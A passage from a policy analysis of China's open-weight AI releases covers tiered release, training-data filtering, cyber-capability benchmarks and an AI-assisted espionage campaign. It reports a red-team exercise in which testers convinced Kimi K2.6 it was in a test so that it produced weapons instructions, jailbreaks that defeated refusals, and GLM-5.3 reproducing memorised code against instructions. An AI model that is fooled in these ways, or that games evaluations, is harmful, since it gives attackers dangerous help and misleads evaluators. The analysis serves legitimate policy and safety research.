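Xi then said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use". He didn't connect misuse with open models. Near the end of the speech, he quoted an old saying that wise people adapt to changes, then called for constant improvement of measures against "loss of control".

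Chinese officials see no contradiction in asking for openness and control in the same speech. Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI also promises equal emphasis on development and security. The formula commits officials to pursuing both but leaves open what to do when the two conflict. "Control" is also ambiguous, since Chinese documents use it for human control over AI, the state's control of technology, and the safe running of industrial machinery.

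Sheehan therefore reads the speech as a restatement of existing policy. A 2023 Chinese initiative on AI governance had a very similar line. He concludes that China won't abandon openness right away, but he had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to it, particularly in a speech that was largely a pitch to other countries. Although he is the most prominent defender of the political case for openness, he found the speech slightly less reassuring than the headlines suggested. Schaefer took the same sentence as a sign that China wasn't ready to give up open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish.

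Xi also said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about American restrictions. China would invite the same complaint if it banned the release of weights on national security grounds.

### What Liang told his investors

Liang made the strongest promise of any developer at a meeting on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on the meeting two days later. Some accounts date the promise to July because minutes of the four-hour conversation leaked late that month, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

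Reports of Liang's wording also differ. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty quotes him calling open source an unshakeable principle that covers even the most powerful models, and asking what good it does ByteDance to keep its model closed. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports only that he said DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open. The Russian quotation is a translation of a retelling, so the more cautious version is safer to use.

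Liang made the statement about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so he presumably knew what a model of that strength could do. He was also speaking to investors who were about to fund him, and who might have preferred to hear that DeepSeek would sell its best model and keep it closed. That makes the promise more credible than a slogan meant for programmers. He put up 40 per cent of the funding himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, so he could risk displeasing the other investors.

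But Liang's argument to investors, as reported, was that a company could publish its models and still make money. That is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek will close its models for profit, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would do with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In December the company reserved the right to withhold models it considers too risky.

Other developers seem to have felt free to choose whether to keep their models open. Around the July conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society researchers that the government had not pressured them to close their models. However, the researchers doubted that the agreement on openness was as durable as the laboratories believed.

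### Which benefits need the newest weights

B counts only the benefits China would lose by withholding its strongest models, since models already published would stay in use and developers could keep publishing weaker ones.

The table gives rough judgements of how much of each benefit would remain under three alternatives to publishing the best model. A "private copy" means the developer gives the weights to a selected organisation under contract.

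| Benefit | Publish only older or weaker models | Host the best model | Give out private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' chips serve the users | Little | None | Most |
| Outsiders adapt and improve models | Most | Little | Some |
| Chinese chipmakers tune their products | Some | Little | Nearly all |
| Chinese institutions run models offline | Some | None | Nearly all |
| Foreigners who distrust Chinese servers become users | Some | Little | Some |
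| Models serve as foreign aid | Most | Some | Some |
| Developers win fame and customers | Little | Some | Little |

The sovereignty argument is weaker than it looks. China's army needs a model's weights, but Beijing could require Moonshot to supply them without a public release. A small provincial bank would have more trouble getting them, but it could probably manage with an older model.

Much the same is true of chips. If eight chipmakers had DeepSeek V4 running on the day of its release, they presumably received it beforehand and didn't need the public download. Moonshot could also ease its own chip shortage by licensing its best model to a few large hosting companies, which could check users and block dangerous requests. It already negotiates with such companies over Kimi K3. But every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

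Factories need the newest weights less than any other users do. Luong argues that small models adapted to a single task, such as spotting faulty products on a production line in Guangdong, matter most to industry. Luong cites an estimate by Nvidia researchers that small models can do most of the routine work inside larger AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. China could withhold every near-frontier model and still keep nearly all the industrial benefits of small ones.

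Foreign aid doesn't need the best model either. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Chinese models only have to be useful, available and widely adopted to change the balance of power in AI. Trivium China (2026) says the models are spreading because they are good enough and cheap enough for many low-risk jobs. Both points support releasing models openly in general, but they also imply that a health ministry in Kenya would lose little if it never received a model that can break into computer networks.

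China would lose more if the improvements stopped. Trivium warns that cutting off access to all new releases could wreck China's competitiveness abroad, and Sharma thinks countries come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have. But each release only has to improve on the last, and it can still be weaker than Moonshot's best internal model. If Moonshot published each model six months late, foreign users would have one extra six-month wait and then receive improvements as often as before. They might turn to American models in the meantime, but the best of those are closed.

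The greater harm from a first restriction may be to trust. Foreign users would keep the copies they hold, but a start-up that plans to build on next year's Qwen wouldn't know whether it would be released. Thorbecke described such anxiety in October, when Beijing had only proposed export controls. A clear rule that covered only the most dangerous models would probably do less damage than an unexplained delay, because users of ordinary models could see that it didn't affect them.

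Developers gain the most fame from releasing their newest weights, and have the best chance of winning customers from American companies, since those customers are unlikely to switch to a much weaker model. Moonshot's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, but K3 was much better than its predecessor, so it's hard to tell how much the free weights contributed. Beijing shares in the prestige. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects China's ambition to write the rules for AI with how good its latest models are. But most of the money goes to the developers, so they have more to lose from a restriction than the state does.

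Chinese firms may also need openness less as they catch up. Publishing weights helps an unknown company get noticed, which matters less once it has one of the world's best models and can charge for it. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* expects openness to continue for now, but argues that its future depends on whether Chinese firms still find it useful once the gap with America narrows. An April 2026 column in the Taipei Times suggested that they might move to a mixture of open and closed models. Moonshot's staff were already divided in May, when its technicians told a writer for The Strategist that the research team favoured open source for what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

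## The case for partial restraint: tiered release and models with dangerous abilities removed

A developer worried about misuse can hold back only its most dangerous models and publish the rest, or it can remove a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules for sorting models by danger, and in the autumn of 2026 Tencent and Moonshot released models that they had deliberately made worse at hacking. If such measures work, China could keep most of the benefits of openness without giving criminals better hacking tools.

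### Sorting models by danger

In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file details with regulators. Those with strategic or frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed, with strictly limited exceptions.

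Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon.

Chen sorts technology by how much it matters to the state, so a model could end up in the top level because it gives China an advantage, even if criminals had no use for it. Huang's list targets misuse, but its hacking clause is far too broad if officials take it literally. Any good programming assistant can find some security flaws, so the clause would cover models that Chinese companies have already published. A usable clause would need a threshold, such as whether the model can build a working attack without expert help.

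Neither proposal is law, but the idea has support. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI, and Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law, have both argued for tiers. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning to ordinary viewers. Since then, the government has drafted export rules that separate prohibited technologies from restricted ones, and DeepSeek has adopted three levels of its own. Tang Jie's remark that open and closed models are the industry's "two legs" is much less specific. It could describe a company that sells its best model for profit and gives away the rest, so it doesn't commit Z.ai to any rule about misuse.

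Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, start from evidence of safety rather than national importance. *Beyond the Binary* describes options between open and closed release. Approved researchers could download the weights of a risky model under a scheme like that of the UK Biobank, which shares medical data only with users it trusts. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without ever receiving its weights. The three researchers accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these options.

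They also give an example of what happens without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But nobody outside the two companies could check, because each applied its own rules.

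The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI comes closest to a procedure a company could follow. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or restricts who can get it.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

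The zone depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after being modified, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because the last factor can change, the same model can move from one zone to another. A model rated red because it can break into widely used software might become yellow once maintainers have fixed that software, so much of the withholding under such a scheme would be temporary.

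### Taking an ability out

Tiers would leave the most dangerous models unpublished, at least for a while. Removing the danger would let developers publish those too.

Most methods of limiting dangerous abilities work on a finished model. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests or try to remove its dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, but neither approach lasts. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

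A developer can instead filter the training data, removing material on a dangerous subject before training starts. The model never learns the subject, so there is no hidden ability for anyone to recover. Anyone who wants the ability needs suitable material and computing power to teach it to the model.

Biology suits this approach because much of the dangerous knowledge sits in specialised papers whose distinctive vocabulary makes them easier to find, and because most people who use a model to write code or emails would never notice that those papers were missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It also warns that filtering huge data sets is expensive, and that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data. A model without virology would presumably also be less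 useful to vaccine developers.

### How long the removal lasts

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of language models' training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (each one an adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of text. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), cite the filtering of a model with 6.9 billion parameters as ten times more robust than the best safeguards that developers add after training. Tse and colleagues note that models in such studies did no worse on unrelated tasks.

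Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which lets a developer remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the page. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering weakened the larger models more in the targeted subject. This is encouraging because the models that worry governments are very large.

A study of protein models is less encouraging. These models are trained on protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to study and design proteins. Some developers already filter the training data. ESM3-open, for example, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested how well this works by training models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters on data with different amounts of filtering, then measuring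 how much computing it took to restore the lost ability. Further training restored nearly all of it, though larger models needed more computing.

These results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood a certain amount of retraining, and the protein study found that enough retraining succeeds. So anyone who wants the ability from a filtered model has to pay for retraining. The cost seems to rise with model size, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so we can't estimate its retraining cost from these experiments.

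Users can also get around the filter without retraining the model, by giving it the virology papers that were left out of its training data. Tse and colleagues therefore warn against relying on filtering alone. Filtering protects better against people who wouldn't know which papers to look for than against a trained biologist.

Filtering also doesn't make a model well behaved. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove unwanted knowledge but not a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Hacking is a hard case for filtering because it depends on a general skill as well as knowledge.

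### Why hacking is harder to remove

Someone who can work out why a program crashes has some of the skills needed to find a security flaw in it. Chinese developers compete hard on how well their models program, and a filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would ruin those models for programmers.

Z.ai's latest flagship model shows another problem. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. The model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. The table gives scores from Z.ai's own tests.

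| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on hardened software) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 |

Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so its cybersecurity gains weren't purely a side effect of better programming. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai hadn't meant to double the model's ability to exploit flaws. That ability grew as the model learned to earn the rewards available in its training.

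Filtering GLM-5.2's training text might have slowed this down but probably would not have prevented it. A developer that wants a harmless model also has to filter the practice tasks. Once it publishes the weights, others can train the model on the tasks it left out. GLM-5.2 was an open model, so any company with enough money, chips and skill could have tried to improve it as Z.ai did. A state would also have the resources to do this, though few criminals would.

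The results in the table also give some support to filtering. GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was far behind it at building attacks on hardened software, so the two skills are at least partly separate. People who repair software mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them. A developer can therefore try to remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to find them.

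### What Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai did

Tencent took this approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November 2026. According to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher hacking risk, and judged that it couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

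This is a real change for Tencent. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety filtering, resistance to tampering or staged release in the documentation for its earlier video model, HunyuanVideo. But the filter can't affect the preview of Hy4 that Tencent had already published in August, which was trained partly on data that Tencent created with its own experts in security and other fields. If the preview learned offensive skills from that data, attackers can still use them.

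According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found hacking-related material scattered through the text and practice tasks it used in the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed that material but kept the general programming material.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the filter. It failed about twice as often but still succeeded at about four tasks in five. The filtered model also beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. The comparison doesn't show how much training would close the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

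Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is weaker than it sounds. If the frontier includes American models that only vetted customers can use, Moonshot could release a model that matches the best of them at hacking without breaking this commitment, even though criminals would gain that ability for the first time. The standard would also allow Moonshot to release more capable models each time the American ones improved.

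Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights rather than weakening the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai announced it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. The weights came out at the end of August. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, also put the open release in August, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the two-week gap, though its October headline could suggest a later date. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger one was still under review.

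Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. At launch, its public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, with 53 disclosed and 2,383 under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). The embargo kept those flaws secret from the public, but the software's maintainers may already have known about them. Even so, two weeks is very little time to repair that many, given how slowly maintainers had patched the flaws Anthropic reported.

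The review doesn't seem to have made the published model much safer. The security company Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). The model didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. Anthropic, a competitor, found that users could weaken whatever refusals it had while keeping most of its abilities (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). So the main benefit of the delay was the head start it gave defenders.

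### When a weakened model is safe enough to publish

The obvious objection to partial restraint is that a developer has no need to withhold the weights if it can remove a dangerous ability permanently, and that removal only briefly delays the release of the dangerous model if anyone can cheaply restore the ability.

In practice, restoring a removed ability takes resources that some attackers lack, so a filter that stops only the less capable attackers could be enough to justify release. In the invented example from earlier, releasing the unmodified model had an expected cost to the state of $3 billion, and withholding it would have lost $2 billion in benefits. If the developer filters the model first, the expected cost falls to $3 billion × r, where r is the share of the original risk that comes from people who can restore the missing ability. The state should then prefer publishing as long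 as r is below two-thirds. If filtering also makes the model less useful, and publishing it is worth only $1.5 billion, r must be below one half.

But if even one group restores the ability and shares the result, everyone has it and r goes back to almost 1, as happened with trained refusals. The value of removing an ability therefore depends largely on whether anyone who can afford to restore it would also want to give it away.

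Anyone who retrained a model to help with biological weapons seems fairly unlikely to share it. A group that spent heavily on building such a model would probably keep it secret, and a virology institute that retrained one for research should know to be careful with it. Hacking is different because companies that test their clients' defences have a legitimate reason to want a model that can break into systems. Some already share their tools with other professionals, and might share a retrained model too. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

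Defenders also lose something when a developer removes hacking ability, because they sometimes need to build an attack to check that a flaw is real. A developer could serve them by publishing the filtered model and offering the full one as a hosted service to people it has vetted. Moonshot has already trained a version of K3.1 without the filter, though only for comparison. Training two large models is expensive. Researchers are working on a cheaper method that keeps the dangerous ability in a separate part of a single model, so the developer can leave that part out of the release. According to Tse and colleagues, this method has been demonstrated only on a small scale.

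This arrangement would withhold a dangerous ability instead of a whole model, and would give Beijing much of what it wants from openness. In biology it could last for years if filtering works as well on large models as on small ones. In hacking it will be harder to sustain, because filtered models keep getting better at hacking too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Kimi K3 even after Moonshot removed the hacking material. If the next model improves as much, its filtered version could match the unfiltered model that Moonshot chose not to publish in 2026. Moonshot would then have to weaken the programming skills its customers want, accept the risk, or withhold the weights.

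## How much harm near-frontier open models make possible

How soon Moonshot faces that choice depends on how much its models can already help an attacker. By December 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months, depending on who measured the gap and how. The evidence that open-weight models help hackers is fairly strong. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and most of it concerns the information models can provide rather than what people can do using the models.

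### How far open models trail

To measure the gap between open and closed models in months, researchers usually find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model and count the time between the two releases. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, did this for open models released since May 2024, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He used one fixed version of a general index because the usual index changes its tests too often for fair comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open model.

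Several groups have measured the gap in hacking ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, made a similar comparison for more general work.

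| Measured by | What the models did | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General tests, as of 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General tests, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Tasks ranked by how long they take people | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks ranked by how long they take experts | 5.7 months |
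| Barry | Combined index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the length of the tasks. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short problems, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated network attack that required 32 steps in order, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI also put less weight on this result because it had fewer networks to test on.

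The measured lag of open models also depends on whether developers can see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag users would notice on unfamiliar work.

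Models may also score well because they have memorised the answers. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model reproduced memorised code even when Irregular prohibited it. Closed models did the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. But high scores for finding flaws in well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code.

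The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counted only those that the public can use, which excludes Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's model available only to vetted defenders. Including it would make the lag in hacking look longer. But criminals can't use Mythos 5 either, so Raschka's comparison is more relevant to marginal harm.

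Finally, models can improve a little or a lot in six months. The latest closed models in AISI's comparison were from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months didn't predict whether open models would make the same jump in that time.

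### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

The first big test of that came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. AISI and CAISI could run only a few of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

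One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. But it never reached the final and most dangerous stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

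The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the 32-step network attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

One success in ten attempts is still worrying, because an attacker can try again. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. But their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the target. In a real company, the nine failed attempts might have alerted somebody.

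Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary attacker compared with its American rivals.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. That would make sense, because American companies block many hacking requests, so a developer distilling their models would collect few good answers to train on. But a developer can avoid this problem by training its model on its own practice tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

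The gap looked much smaller a few weeks later. According to Kumari, Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench found that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. By that measure, Z.ai had published the weights of a model about as good at building browser attacks as the one Anthropic had held back in April. American frontier models had improved in the meantime. The two governments' figure for the best models, 20 of 41 flaws, is much higher than either score, although the set-ups may have differed.

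Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them so that a malicious web page could read any file on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned two known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, for $20.40. On Anthropic's harder private test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in only 4 of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

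Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who ran the tests for Anthropic, point out in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required a victim to click only once. They are possible because Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before it sends users the updated browser, so an attacker can read the code, work out the flaw and attack people who haven't received the update.

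The Firefox attacks required no new discoveries, and they show how a defender's head start can backfire. Every repair that Mythos helps produce also points attackers to a flaw in machines that haven't been updated. Mozilla can ship fixes faster, but a hospital that updates its computers twice a year would still be exposed between updates.

The marginal harm is harder to estimate. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, often at lower cost. Aisle, an AI security company, said in June that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle was advertising its product, but skilled attackers have always found flaws without frontier models. A new open model therefore adds less for them than for someone who could never have built the $20 attack alone but knows enough to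 choose the flaws and use the result.

### Models that don't refuse

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with offensive hacking and with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

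A criminal with ordinary access to both models would therefore get more hacking help from the weaker one, so a lag of several months is less reassuring than it looks.

Closed models can be misused too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker could use such a jailbreak until the company noticed and blocked it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on, but they were comparing their own employer's model with a rival's. The Far.ai results suggest that not every closed model would have done as well as Claude.

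Better refusals in GLM-5.2 would have helped mainly on hosted services, since anyone with the weights could have removed them with little effort. SaferAI's result means that attackers did not even need to do that.

### What the biology tests measure

In August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because anyone with the weights could do the same. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about troubleshooting and the practical laboratory knowledge that scientists rarely write down. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The top models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

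OpenAI accepted that the release could add something to what people could do in biology. But the Chinese models' scores support its judgement that the added danger wasn't substantial, since a would-be attacker could already have downloaded one of those models. The scores also show that this kind of test can reveal little about later models. Once several models score nearly as well as experts, even a much more dangerous successor can score only a few points higher.

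Since then, developers have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. In February 2026 Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. Anthropic could at least monitor how people used Opus 4.6 and cut off their access.

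If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the spring's best closed models in biology, the first open model of about Opus 4.6's ability may already be public, but this is a guess. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but AISI warns against using its hacking tests to judge any other ability. A company that trains hard on programming could easily have a model that is much better at hacking than at virology. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

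Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to drop its restrictions. The company interfered with the model's instructions and persuaded it that it was in a test environment. Kimi K2.6 then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons including sarin, and offered to write a plan for an attack with AI-designed pathogens, according to CBS News. Mindgard reported its findings to Moonshot and got no reply.

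The episode is alarming but doesn't establish much about biological weapons. CBS News doesn't mention anyone checking whether the recipes would work, and a language model without its restrictions will produce a plan for nearly anything, even if the plan is bad. Even with a correct recipe, a person would still have to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and keep it alive, and many amateurs would fail at those steps.

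Uplift trials would give better evidence, but none of these results for Chinese models comes from one. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well two groups of volunteers complete laboratory work or planning, one with a model's help and one without. Even a trial would leave some doubt, because volunteers with a few weeks and a harmless substitute for a pathogen are not much like a terrorist group with two years. The AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

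So a Chinese official who wanted a scientific reason to block a model over biology would have some grounds for worry but no measurement of p, the chance of serious misuse, and an official who wanted to release the model could cite that gap. Officials have much more evidence about hacking, including real attacks.

### Attacks with a Chinese model

On 17 October 2026 an espionage group linked to China began a campaign against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and chip firms. The security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda, traced 11 days of this activity to a single control server. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX, a program that connects an AI model to hacking tools and divides the work among several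 agents. The group mostly used DeepSeek as the model.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers operated inside nine organisations, where they installed a hidden means of access. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in, so nine is the safer number for completed harm. In one of those cases, the agents forged an administrator's credentials at a Greek government body and read people's email.

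The model mostly made the hacking faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a human hacker can type up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. When one route failed, the agents tried another. But the techniques were familiar, and in the Greek case the operator gave the agents authentication keys from a 2022 export of the mail server's directory. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools will let "small teams" attack many targets at once. The operator still stepped in at decision points, and Google's analysts said they had no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

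This case gives little support to the argument against open release. News accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model or paid for the hosted service. If it used the service, DeepSeek could have cut it off, and publishing the weights made no difference. ARTEX's documentation suggests that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. If the group works for the Chinese state, it could probably get a Chinese model whether or not the developer published it. In that case, m, the part of the harm that withholding would prevent, is close to zero.

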